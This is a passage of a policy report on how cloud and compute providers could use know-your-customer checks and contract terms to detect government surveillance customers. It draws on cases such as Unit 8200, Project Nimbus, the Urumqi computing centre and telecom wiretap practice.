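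Microsoft told Reuters that it did not think ICE was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians (Singh, 2026). It had given much the same assurance about the Israeli ministry in May 2025. The assurance about ICE would be more convincing if Microsoft explained what it had checked, for example whether it had asked ICE what the new data was.

Al Munasseq, the Israeli permit app at issue in the Dutch privacy complaint, is harder to dismiss as ordinary office work. According to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026), Palestinians submit fingerprints and photographs through the app, and permit holders must send a selfie with their location to prove they have returned. One woman told researchers from the campaign group Ekō that she feared the authorities would always know where she lived and where she was. The Israeli defence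 ministry unit that runs the app called it "entirely voluntary" and said Palestinians could get every service by other means.

The purpose of this system is public, since anyone can download the app and read what it asks for. The dispute is over whether the permit system is lawful, and opening the files would not resolve that. Microsoft told Anadolu that it does not monitor customer workloads, for data protection reasons, and that it would answer regulators' questions. In early December 2026 the Irish regulator was still waiting for Microsoft's answers about parts of the same app in Irish data centres.

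## What can checks on a customer's identity and purpose catch?

Microsoft knew that its customer was Israel's Unit 8200, but its headquarters apparently never established what the unit wanted the storage for. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to establish both a customer's identity and its purpose. Banks use them against money launderers, and since 2023 researchers, the US government and Microsoft have proposed versions for compute providers. The checks can expose a customer that hides behind another company and help a provider decide which customers to question. They do much less against a spy agency that signs up under its own name and doesn't disclose its plans.

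### How a bank checks its customers

US banks follow roughly these steps, mostly under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the Patriot Act of 2001:

1. Identification. The bank collects a name, address and identity number, and verifies them against documents or official registries.
2. Beneficial owners. If the customer is a company, the bank finds out which people ultimately own or control it. US rules count anyone who holds at least 25% or has substantial control.
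3. Risk rating. The bank asks what the account is for and what payments to expect, then rates the customer by country and line of business. It examines riskier customers more closely, for example by asking where their money comes from.
4. Transaction monitoring. Software compares payments with the expected activity and with known criminal patterns. Staff review its alerts.
5. Suspicious activity reports. If staff can't explain an alert, the bank reports it to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. It may not tell the customer.

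The bank doesn't have to prove a crime. It passes on a suspicion, and investigators who can demand documents take over.

Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion, such as splitting a large cash deposit into several below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

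### Looking for trafficking in payment records

Banks also look for human trafficking, which is the closest precedent for finding a rights abuse from business records alone. The red flags FinCEN published in 2014 include an employer that cashes its workers' pay cheques and puts most of the money back into its own account, and a payroll with large deductions for food and housing. A farm may have an innocent reason for such deductions, and FinCEN warned that no single flag proves trafficking.

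These flags are informative because trafficking is done for profit. Wages that return to the employer are part of the exploitation, and the bank can see those payments without reading private messages. A compute provider's usage records seldom show abuse so directly; a bill for storing intercepted calls, for example, looks like a bill for storing music.

Even so, most bank alerts do not result in a report to the authorities. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, published figures from 19 institutions. In one year their staff had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all the reports, about one alert in 625 would have prompted an inquiry.

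That figure understates the value of the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 70% of those who answered had used bank reports in investigations. Both figures cover financial crime in general, so the rate for trafficking alone could be quite different.

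Banks have also failed to act on warning signs about customers they knew well. Deutsche Bank took on Jeffrey Epstein in 2013, five years after his conviction for a sex offence involving a minor, and rated him high-risk. According to New York's financial regulator, the bank then processed payments to people publicly accused of helping him abuse young women, and more than $800,000 in suspicious cash withdrawals. The regulator fined the bank $150 million in 2020, partly over this account.

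### The proposal for compute providers

Egan and Heim adapted the bank model to AI chips in 2023. Under their scheme, a provider would check any customer whose computing use approached a threshold, set at about the amount used to train the largest models of the time. The provider would collect the company's registration, directors and owners, verify them against government registries, and ask for a broad description of what the computing was for. If the customer planned to rent the chips to others, the provider would check them too.

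The provider would then watch for use that didn't match what the customer had described, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but seemed to be training one. It would report "high-risk" customers to the US government. Signs of high risk would include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, unclear sources of funding, and strong links to a country of concern.

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a later comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) name domestic surveillance by the Chinese Communist Party among the uses that controls should prevent. However, they still endorse a trigger based on the amount of computing, a threshold of 10^26 operations for training one model.

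Surveillance could stay far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose Unit 8200 had reached its goal of a million calls an hour, each lasting three minutes, and transcribed them all. If one chip can transcribe 50 hours of audio in an hour, the unit would need 1,000 chips. If each chip ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, they would take nearly eight years to perform 10^26 operations. None of those operations would count toward the threshold anyway, because it covers training and transcription is inference.

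### US rules on foreign customers

According to the law firm Blank Rome, a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would require US infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and to report foreigners who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also restrict or bar customers from particular countries. Fortune (2024) reported that providers would have to hand over foreign customers' names and IP addresses, and that providers were worried about losing ground to rivals in countries without such rules.

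Microsoft supported know-your-customer (KYC) checks in principle but asked the Department of Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from its proposed rule, according to Friedman (2024), *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*. The department does not seem to have finished the rule. The entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy, still lists it as a proposal (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*), and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI reporting requirement.

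The US government has since turned to export controls. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had worked on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export (CM Trade Law, 2026). In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that providing chips to train an AI model might still require a licence if the supplier knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

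The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), but the bill still needed the Senate's approval. It would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of US technology only where that use poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), included one mention of human rights. Representative Michael Baumgartner gave surveillance through spyware, location tracking or biometric identification as his first example of a use the bill could stop. US export law counts the protection of human rights as part of foreign policy, so an administration could use the power against human rights abuses if it chose to.

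The department acted without the bill in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the interim rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A provider therefore has to find out who owns its customer. But BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, says the rule is meant to protect national security and prevent evasion of chip controls, and does not mention human rights. India and Israel are not under a US arms embargo, so the rule would not require a licence for renting to the Delhi police or the Israeli ministry.

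### Microsoft's call for mandatory screening

Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* had already urged AI companies to know "their customer, their cloud, and their content". On 8 December 2026, Smith asked Congress to make customer checks compulsory in an AI safety law, which he wants passed in the first half of 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law*). Providers would screen customers that develop AI on their machines and report questionable behaviour. *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026) presents the proposal as part of the effort to limit China's access to advanced AI.

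Microsoft's white paper *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes that providers identify who gets "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk AI capabilities, and who ultimately controls that access. Providers would also check whether later activity points to a hijacked account, evasion or "serious misuse". KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) adds that the checks would extend to intermediaries.

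Mass surveillance could count as serious misuse, but the proposal covers only access to frontier-scale computing or high-risk AI capabilities. Unit 8200's archive was mainly storage, so Microsoft would probably not have had to screen the unit, even though it was the customer behind Microsoft's scandal.

### Checks that target rights abuse

A scheme aimed at rights abuse would have to select customers by what they do, whatever the size of their order.

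| Question | Checks aimed at security threats | Checks aimed at rights abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Which customers to examine? | Foreign customers, or those that buy very large amounts of computing | Police, intelligence, border, prison and military bodies, and their contractors |
| What makes a customer risky? | A blacklist entry, or links to a hostile country | The agency's own record in court rulings, UN findings and documented cases |
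| What to ask about purpose? | Whether the customer is training a large model, and for whom | Whose data goes in, where it comes from, what officers do with the results, and under what law |
| Which associates matter? | Owners, directors and funders | The same, plus the companies that supply its surveillance software |

The questions about purpose distinguished the search for missing children in Delhi from the scanning of protesters. The vendor question is useful because its answer is easier to verify. A police force can describe its project vaguely, but its use of a contractor known for selling crowd-scanning software is a concrete warning, and the contractor's engineers may already be on the provider's support calls.

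This kind of screening is practical. Ericsson, the telecom equipment maker, already considers the customer, country and purpose when it reviews sensitive sales. The work would also require few staff. If a large provider had 500 customers with police, military or intelligence functions and spent 40 hours a year on each, it would need 20,000 hours, or about 11 full-time employees.

Deciding what to do about a suspicion is harder. A bank that suspects a crime reports it to a government that wants to catch the criminal. If a compute provider suspects the government's own police force, its report would go to the abuser's colleagues. A US provider with doubts about the immigration agency ICE could hardly expect the Treasury to investigate. The US government might be more interested in a foreign abuser, depending on whether the abuser was an ally. So the provider would have to investigate and decide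 for itself, with none of the powers that investigators have.

### The Urumqi Cloud Computing Center

In November 2020 the New York Times reported that the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center in Xinjiang was using Intel and Nvidia chips to analyse surveillance footage. Chinese authorities had detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the region. Both companies said they had been unaware of what they called misuse of their technology. They had sold the chips rather than leased them, but a check on the buyer would have faced the same obstacles as a check on a customer leasing compute.

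The machine came from Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A check on Sugon's identity and owners would have shown a state-linked manufacturer with many kinds of customers, like much of China's computer industry. A check against US blacklists would have found nothing until June 2019, when the Commerce Department listed Sugon over the military uses of its supercomputers. In October 2019, when the center was already running, the department listed Xinjiang's police and several surveillance companies, this time explicitly for repression.

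A seller would have learned more from the machine's destination than from the end user's identity. The center's name suggests an ordinary municipal facility, and a cloud center serves other agencies, so knowing the end user would not have shown whose footage it processed. In February 2018 Human Rights Watch described a police system in Xinjiang that combined camera footage and other personal data to pick out people for possible detention. That August, members of a UN committee cited reports that China was holding up to a million Uyghurs. From then on, any seller that knew a powerful computer was headed for Urumqi had a strong reason to ask who would use it and what for, much stronger than in 2016.

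A buyer check would therefore have justified questions, and probably a refusal of any later deliveries. It could not have brought back chips already installed, whereas a compute provider can cut off access at any time, as Heim and Egan point out. But the provider would have to repeat the check as conditions changed. A customer approved in 2016 could have become a very different risk by 2018 without changing its name, owners or address.

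### When the name is known and the purpose is hidden

Identity checks work well against customers who need a false identity, such as money launderers, because the false identity may give them away. A police force that commits abuses can apply under its own name, pass every check of identity, ownership and funding, and give its purpose as "public safety".

Egan and Heim concede that providers can collect customers' statements of purpose but would struggle to verify them. They suggest comparing the statements with usage records, but that can't distinguish one kind of face matching from another.

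A stated purpose can still help the provider later. Suppose the Israeli ministry had told Microsoft in writing that the Dutch storage held office backups. When the Guardian reported that it held phone calls, Microsoft could have demanded an explanation of the contradiction that day, instead of first working out what to look for. A provider could also look more closely at customers who refuse to state a purpose, or who give one so vague that it could cover anything. Refusal alone proves little, because an honest agency may have legitimate secrets.

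Agencies also reveal more than this argument assumes. LEO Technologies advertised its jail-call system, Delhi's police described theirs to a court, and Unit 8200 reportedly told Microsoft's local staff that its files were audio. In each case somebody outside the agency could have learned the purpose, or much of it, by asking. Where only the provider's staff know the purpose, whistleblower rewards, which are already part of the bank system, could help more than identity checks. US law offers financial rewards to people who report money laundering, and Egan and Heim suggest the same for compute. A reward would give employees who aren't bound by a foreign secrecy law a reason to speak up.

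### Front companies and resellers

Ownership checks matter most when an agency hides behind a company. Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make such hiding harder. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed most of the register's value for this purpose.

Even a complete register depends on what the owners declare, and spy agencies are good at producing convincing paperwork. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970 and concealed their ownership through Liechtenstein. Governments around the world bought its machines for decades. The full story became public only in 2020, after journalists obtained the agencies' internal histories. A compute provider's compliance department would probably do no better than those governments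 at spotting a hidden owner.

Checks on identity and purpose might catch simpler disguises, such as a company with no staff, no other business and an unexplained source of money that suddenly orders hundreds of chips. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators could make spot checks on the few customers that buy very large amounts. Spot checks could work for small surveillance contractors only if somebody had already narrowed down the list of customers to check.

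Resellers cause a more common problem. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, November 2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access to US chips. A check on Megaspeed alone would not identify the companies using the chips. To find them, the provider has to rely on the reseller's own checks, and the reseller loses a sale whenever it finds something wrong. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have put the duty to check customers directly on foreign resellers. But Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes a duty to identify foreign customers and report AI training, which leaves out a domestic surveillance project.

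Providers could also check whether they share customers. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Egan and Heim propose it for catching customers who split a large job between providers, and note that US antitrust law may restrict such cooperation. It could also warn a provider that a new customer has just left a competitor over alleged abuse. Whoever received Unit 8200's recordings in August 2025 could have learned this from newspapers, but newspapers don't cover most suspended customers.

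### The cost to lawful customers

Banks have often found it cheaper to drop risky customers than to examine them. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which represents American charities working abroad, about two thirds of these charities reported trouble with banks, including delayed transfers and closed accounts. Compute providers would have the same incentive, since a small lessor that earns a few hundred dollars a month from a clinic in Myanmar won't spend 40 hours investigating it.

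Egan and Heim's list of warning signs includes coming from a country on an international money-laundering blacklist, which in 2023 meant North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. That sign could flag a news site run by Burmese exiles as well as the army it reports on. Egan and Heim's scheme would not affect the news site because it applies only to huge amounts of computing. A scheme to detect rights abuse would have no such threshold, so it would need to exempt some customers based on what they do, and treat a country's record as a reason to examine its security agencies rather than everyone who lives there.

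Checks also create a file on every customer. The proposed records include the home addresses, nationalities and identity numbers of a company's owners. For a dissident group, a leak of that file or a government demand for it could be more dangerous than anything the checks prevent. A provider could reduce the risk by asking only customers with security functions for full details, and by verifying owners' identities without keeping the documents.

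Some abusers would move to a provider that asks fewer questions. Heim and Egan use this argument against blanket restrictions on Chinese customers, and cloud companies have made it about screening in general. It supports common rules more than doing nothing, and Microsoft now proposes a shared international baseline for customer checks. The argument also applies to some customers more than others. An army that a provider turns away can buy its own servers, while an aid group in the same country may have no alternative.

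## Can contract terms give a provider the right to know and to act?

A provider can ask any customer what a system is for, but the customer has to answer only if the contract requires it. Some standard contracts do. Amazon's, for example, lets it demand information from a customer it suspects and suspend the service two business days after giving notice. But a government with a billion dollars to spend can negotiate these powers away, and leaked documents suggest that Israel did so in Project Nimbus, its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon.

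### What the standard contracts forbid

The three largest cloud providers use similar wording in their acceptable use policies. AWS (2021) and Microsoft bar customers from breaking the law or violating "the rights of others". Google Cloud protects only the "legal rights" of others, but it also bans "invasive" purposes. None of the three general policies mentions surveillance.

A contract term that bans illegal use does little to restrain a state, because the state writes its own laws. A ban on violating rights could cover mass interception, but someone has to decide which rights count and under what law. California law governs Google's online contract with a foreign customer by default, and it offers little help in deciding whether Delhi police may scan protesters.

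Providers are more specific about particular products. Google forbids users of its office software to record calls without consent where the law requires it, but this clause doesn't cover its storage service. Under Microsoft's *AI code of conduct*, customers may not use its AI services in any way that can harm individuals or society. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* banned ongoing surveillance of people without their consent. That ban would not have applied to Unit 8200's archive, which was mostly storage. When Microsoft said in August 2025 that its standard terms rule out mass surveillance, it was probably interpreting the general clause about other people's rights.

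CoreWeave has the most explicit terms of the smaller firms that lease GPUs. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) bans content meant to invade anyone's privacy and content that encourages harm on grounds such as ethnicity, religion or immigration status. It also bans monitoring network traffic without permission, though a security service could usually get permission from the state phone company. Nebius bars customers from breaching privacy and data protection laws. Fluidstack's *Acceptable Use* (2025) bans anything that is unlawful or may endanger a person.

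All six companies restrict cryptocurrency mining by name. Mining can cost them money directly, and they have written a precise rule against it.

### Who may investigate, and when?

AWS (2026) requires customers to supply any information it reasonably requests to check that they are complying with the contract. Google's terms, as of April 2026, let it review a customer's applications and data to investigate a suspected violation. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) also give it the right to read customers' information. Nebius may copy the entire memory of a customer's virtual machine after a violation, though confidential computing would make the copy unreadable.

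| Provider | Right to investigate | Notice before suspension |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Yes, and the customer must supply information | Two business days, or none for illegal content |
| Google Cloud | Yes, including the customer's data | 24 hours, though another clause allows immediate suspension |
| Microsoft | Automated checks on AI services; the general policy mentions no others | "Reasonable notice", unless Microsoft thinks the matter urgent |
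| CoreWeave | Yes, including reading information | None |
| Nebius | Yes, including copying memory | None |
| Fluidstack | None in its use policy | None set in its use policy |

None of these documents gives the provider a general right to send in an auditor. AWS comes closest when it installs its own servers on a customer's premises, because the customer must then let AWS staff in to inspect the equipment.

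These powers are broad, but the provider can use most of them only after it suspects something. CoreWeave says it has no obligation to investigate, and reserves the right to do so only for violations of which it has "actual knowledge". Nebius promises to examine content when somebody affected by it complains, but only if the customer has made that content public. A person whose phone calls are stored in a private archive could not use this procedure. That person also could not sue under the contract to enforce Google's policy, because Google's terms give outsiders no rights under it.

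Published terms also show little of what large governments have agreed to. If a customer signs a separate paper contract with Google, that contract replaces the online terms. Even under the online terms, a signed order takes precedence over the acceptable use policy.

### What Google expected from Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud and AI services to Israeli government bodies, including the military. In a December 2020 email, a Google lawyer warned executives that winning the bid would mean accepting a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Israel could change the contract on its own, and Google would have almost no ability to sue it for breaches. The email appears in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*.

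Google also assessed the Project Nimbus contract internally before winning it, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal*. It estimated that an Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. Its staff warned that Israel might use the services for human rights violations, including in the West Bank, and expected to have "very limited visibility" into what the customer did. Google could not restrict which services or information the government moved to the cloud, even for the defence ministry and the security agency Shin Bet. Israel could use the services for anything that didn't break the law that applied to it, and Israeli courts would have exclusive jurisdiction.

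The contract also provided for a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would train alongside the government's security agencies and receive information from the government that they could not share with Google. Google noted that it had no such arrangement with any other country. So the employees likely to know most about how Israel used the service could not tell Google, which had to enforce the rules.

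Google hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to vet the deal, and the consultancy advised withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. Google's own staff recommended getting extra assurances from Israel. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether Google asked for them, but by 2022 its full range of AI tools was available to the defence ministry.

### Which terms apply?

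Google has repeatedly said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Israel's published overview of the contract contradicts at least part of this. According to the overview, only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply, and the finance ministry keeps them confidential. The Intercept also found an Israeli document on the Nimbus software marketplace that rules out any "permitted use" restrictions.

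Google's statement could still be literally true. In a second internal report, written after it won the contract, Google recorded that Israel had agreed to the acceptable use policy. Its staff had seen little risk of a violation, because they didn't expect a government to post harmful content itself. They seem to have understood the policy as a rule against things like sexual images and viruses. If Google's terms conflicted with Israel's requirements, the interpretation most favourable to Israel would prevail. So the policy may apply to Nimbus and still give Google almost no power over surveillance.

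The same report noted that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away". When reporters asked an Israeli finance ministry lawyer whether the companies could ever stop the service, he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

### The ban on suspension and the coded payments

In October 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published more of the terms, based on leaked finance ministry documents that included a final version of the contract. According to their article, which The Wire reprinted, the contract bars the companies from restricting Israel's use of the services, even if Israel breaks the companies' own terms. A company that restricted use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

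The reporters also described a secret signal. Courts that order a cloud company to hand over data often forbid it to tell the customer. Under the contract, a company in that position would reportedly have to warn Israel anyway:

1. The company hands Israeli data to a foreign authority under an order it may not disclose.
2. Within 24 hours it pays Israel a sum in shekels that begins with that country's dialling code, followed by zeros to make four digits. The United States (+1) would be 1,000 shekels and Italy (+39) would be 3,900.
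3. If the order forbids it even to hint at the country, the company pays 100,000 shekels.

The payment follows the transfer, so it couldn't stop the first disclosure. Israel would learn from the payment that an investigation was under way and could then move its remaining data.

Both companies deny evading court orders. Amazon told Engadget that it has no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Google called the accusations false and said that "an RFP does not reflect a final contract", meaning that a request for bids may contain terms the parties later drop (Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*). But the reporters say they saw the final contract, and Google declined to tell them which demands it had accepted. Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever used the code. Israel's finance ministry denied that it makes companies break the law,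 calling the suggestion baseless, but confirmed that both are under "stringent contractual obligations".

### Why Israel wanted these terms

Israeli officials feared that a foreign court would order a company to hand over their data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from US cloud companies even when the servers are abroad. The officials also worried that campaigners would sue the companies under European laws over human rights violations. They thought such cases unlikely when they drafted the contract, two years before the war in Gaza began.

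They also feared that a company would cut Israel off because its employees or shareholders objected. Microsoft did disable services to the defence ministry in 2025. The Guardian reported that Microsoft had earlier bid for Nimbus and lost, partly because it refused some of the terms.

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli army had moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians by facial recognition, according to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026). Skai.gr's *Πώς παρακολουθεί το Ισραήλ τους Παλαιστίνιους με τη βοήθεια υπηρεσίας της Amazon* (2026) adds that the uploads reportedly included videos and intelligence material. The army had told Amazon about this use, according to Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026).

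If so, Amazon didn't need to detect anything, although its spokesperson had said in 2025 that the company could not see customers' workloads. If the Nimbus terms covered the photographs, Amazon could not have refused them or switched off the face matching without breaching its contract.

### Information, a trigger and a remedy

A contract term helps a provider detect and stop abuse only if the provider receives information, a defined event requires it to act on that information, and it has a useful remedy. Amazon may have had the information about the photographs but no remedy. Microsoft could suspend Unit 8200's services, but it needed a newspaper report to know what to look for. AWS's standard contract covers information and remedy but lacks a triggering event, since AWS has no obligation to ask a police force any questions until it suspects a breach.

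CoreWeave requires customers to report suspected violations of its policy, including their own, but an abuser is unlikely to report itself. A more useful rule in its trial programme, ARENA, requires customers to attend periodic check-ins about their account, but the programme isn't open to government agencies.

Providers can write precise triggers when their revenue is at stake. In September 2026 Google widened its grounds for suspending customers and introduced penalties for "Customer Malfeasance", which includes dishonesty and dodging fees, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). A provider could write equally precise clauses for police, military and intelligence customers:

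| Clause | What the provider learns | Trigger | What the provider may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose declaration | Whose data goes in, where it comes from, which law allows it, which contractors are involved | An order for face matching, transcription or very large storage | Withhold that service until the customer answers |
| Notice of changed use | The new purpose or the new group of people | The change itself, or storage that doubles within six months | Demand an explanation within 14 days |
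| Staged suspension | Whether the customer will cooperate | No answer, a false answer, or a credible outside report | Freeze new capacity, then switch off the service in question, then terminate with 90 days to move data |
| Record keeping | How the customer used the service before it left | The start of an inquiry | Keep usage records until the inquiry ends |

A provider could apply the doubling rule using only its billing records. The rule would have applied to the US immigration agency ICE, whose data on Azure more than tripled in six months. Whistleblowers say Microsoft raised the Israeli ministry's storage quotas in August 2025. If they are right, a freeze on new capacity would have prevented the increase.

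Under these clauses, a false or missing answer is itself a breach of contract. If Delhi police had declared a search for missing children and then scanned protesters, their provider could have acted on the false declaration without deciding whether the scanning was constitutional. But the provider would still have had to learn about the scanning from someone else.

### Would a government sign?

Some public bodies buy on fairly ordinary terms. The terms Google (2026) filed for British public-sector buyers repeat its standard clauses on changing and discontinuing services. A city police force that needs a transcription service has little bargaining power and would probably accept a purpose declaration as routine paperwork.

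Intelligence agencies would be much harder to persuade. They could hardly put the source of intercepted calls in writing for a foreign company, and they would object to any clause that let a newspaper report trigger a suspension. As a compromise, an agency could make the declaration to a few cleared employees at the provider's headquarters, who could recommend suspension without telling their colleagues why. This would reverse the Google arrangement, where clearances kept information away from the company. Israel would presumably have refused it, and had no reason to concede, since two large companies accepted its terms.

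If only one provider insists on these clauses, it may lose the contract, as Microsoft lost Nimbus. Legislators could prevent this by making a minimum version compulsory, so that no customer could negotiate it away.

A provider that can't get these clauses can still decline the deal, and it has the most leverage before it signs. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague who read parts of the Google documents, argues that accepting a contract that prevents the provider from checking for abuse "flies against the whole idea of due diligence" (Asser Institute, *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*, 2025). He thinks Google's knowledge of this restriction could expose it to liability, though the Cisco ruling has since made such suits harder to bring in the United States. Alphabet, Google's parent company, opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent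 audit of its checks on customers' surveillance and military use. Its board considered the existing oversight sufficient.

### Should a foreign company be able to switch off a government?

Governments run hospitals, courts and pension systems on rented servers. A company that can switch off those servers has power over people who never voted for it, and its own government may press it to use that power. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. Whichever account is right, the case shows why even an institution that investigates atrocities might want a contract its provider can't break. Israel isn't alone in worrying about foreign control, and AWS now offers a European Sovereign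 Cloud with its own contract addendum.

This is a good argument against letting a provider cut off a whole ministry overnight, and it supports long notice periods, guaranteed access to essential services and an independent arbitrator for disputes. But an army that loses a face-matching service can still pay its soldiers and run its hospitals, so the argument does little to justify the Nimbus terms, which reportedly protect every use that Israeli law allows, whether or not the state depends on it.

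The sovereignty objection is also strongest when a government is accountable to the people its systems affect. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, so Israel's sovereignty gives them no say over how its army uses their photographs.

The objection is also weak against a duty to answer questions, because that duty leaves every service running. It is harder to handle a government that refuses to answer because it has a legitimate secret, but an arbitrator with a security clearance could hear the explanation and tell the provider only whether it was adequate.

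## What did telecom companies know about surveillance on their networks?

Long before governments rented cloud servers, they made phone companies help with wiretaps. What a company knew depended mostly on whether the state had to ask it for each one. An operator knew how many wiretaps there were and could refuse some of them if agencies needed its help each time, but it knew almost nothing if they had their own connection to the network. Equipment makers such as Ericsson and Nokia seldom run the networks they sell, so they have had to judge the risk of abuse mainly before the sale.

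### Wiretaps that go through the operator

In lawful interception, an operator copies a suspect's calls and messages to the authorities as they happen, under a legal order. Many countries make the necessary equipment a condition of the operator's licence. Where an operator follows the standards of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, the process works roughly like this:

1. An agency obtains a warrant, from a court or a minister for example, and sends it to the operator.
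2. A few security-cleared employees check that the agency has the authority it claims and that the warrant is valid in form.
3. They enter the target's phone number or other identifier into a control system.
4. The network connects the target's calls as usual but also sends a copy to the agency's monitoring centre. Details such as numbers and times travel separately from the sound.
5. The employees stop the copying when the warrant expires.

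The agency receives only what the operator sends, and can't explore the rest of the network.

The operator can count warrants because each one passes through its staff. Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure report* (2014) covers 29 countries, including at least ten where no local operator had published such information before. In the year to March 2014, Vodafone received 7,677 interception demands in the Czech Republic. It received 5,778 demands for communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and from where) in Albania and two in Belgium.

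An operator with such figures could notice a sudden rise before an election. But Vodafone warned against comparing countries, because authorities count differently and one warrant can cover many people. In its example, a single warrant against five people with several accounts and devices each could count as more than 100 separate intrusions.

Vodafone could also refuse demands, and did so mostly because the paperwork was faulty or an agency had cited the wrong legal power. It had not recorded the refusals well enough to publish a total. It could seldom object to a demand's purpose, because its staff processed demands "blind", without knowing what the investigation was about. If a compliant judge signed a warrant against a journalist, the paperwork would look normal. The cleared employees could not discuss a demand even with their own managers, and Vodafone's outside auditors could not verify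 the figures.

An operator that controls interception on its network may also discover interception by somebody else. In 2005 Vodafone's Greek subsidiary asked Ericsson, which had made its switches, why some text messages were not arriving. Ericsson found hidden software that was copying the calls of more than 100 people, including the prime minister. Vodafone had not set up lawful interception on those switches, so, as with cryptocurrency mining, nobody had to work out the purpose to know that the activity was illegitimate. Vodafone then removed the software, which made it harder for investigators to find out who had been listening.

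### When the state has its own connection

Under direct access, a government agency has a permanent link into the network and chooses the targets itself. The operator never receives a warrant that it could count or question. Vodafone said in 2014 that the law required direct access in "a small number of countries", which it did not name. The digital rights group Access Now concluded from Vodafone's account of national laws that Albania, Qatar, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Hungary could possibly access Vodafone's networks without the company's control.

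An operator can know a lot about one kind of surveillance on its network and nothing about another. Deutsche Telekom's *Croatia* reports that the company's Croatian subsidiary gave police, courts and prosecutors 1,183 traffic records in 2024, down from 1,482 the year before. These figures exclude classified requests. The subsidiary has no figure for intercepted lines, because the law gives the interception agency permanent access to the subsidiary's equipment. Deutsche Telekom reports the same gap in *North Macedonia* and *Romania*, and in those countries it is not allowed to publish figures for traffic records either.

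Besides lacking statistics, an operator may be unable to check whether an interception has a warrant. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Russian system that let security services intercept calls without showing the operator a warrant. The court found such a system particularly prone to abuse, because an officer can use it just as easily without a warrant.

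### TeliaSonera in Central Asia and the Caucasus

TeliaSonera, a Swedish-Finnish phone company, owned operators in several former Soviet republics. In 2012 Swedish television reported that security services there had direct access to the networks. Charter 97's *Access dictators to western technology needed to limit*, a reprint of an article from the campaign group Freedom House, relays the claim that security services in Azerbaijan, Belarus and Uzbekistan had complete access and could intercept calls and text messages. TeliaSonera held its interest in Belarus through a stake in a Turkish operator.

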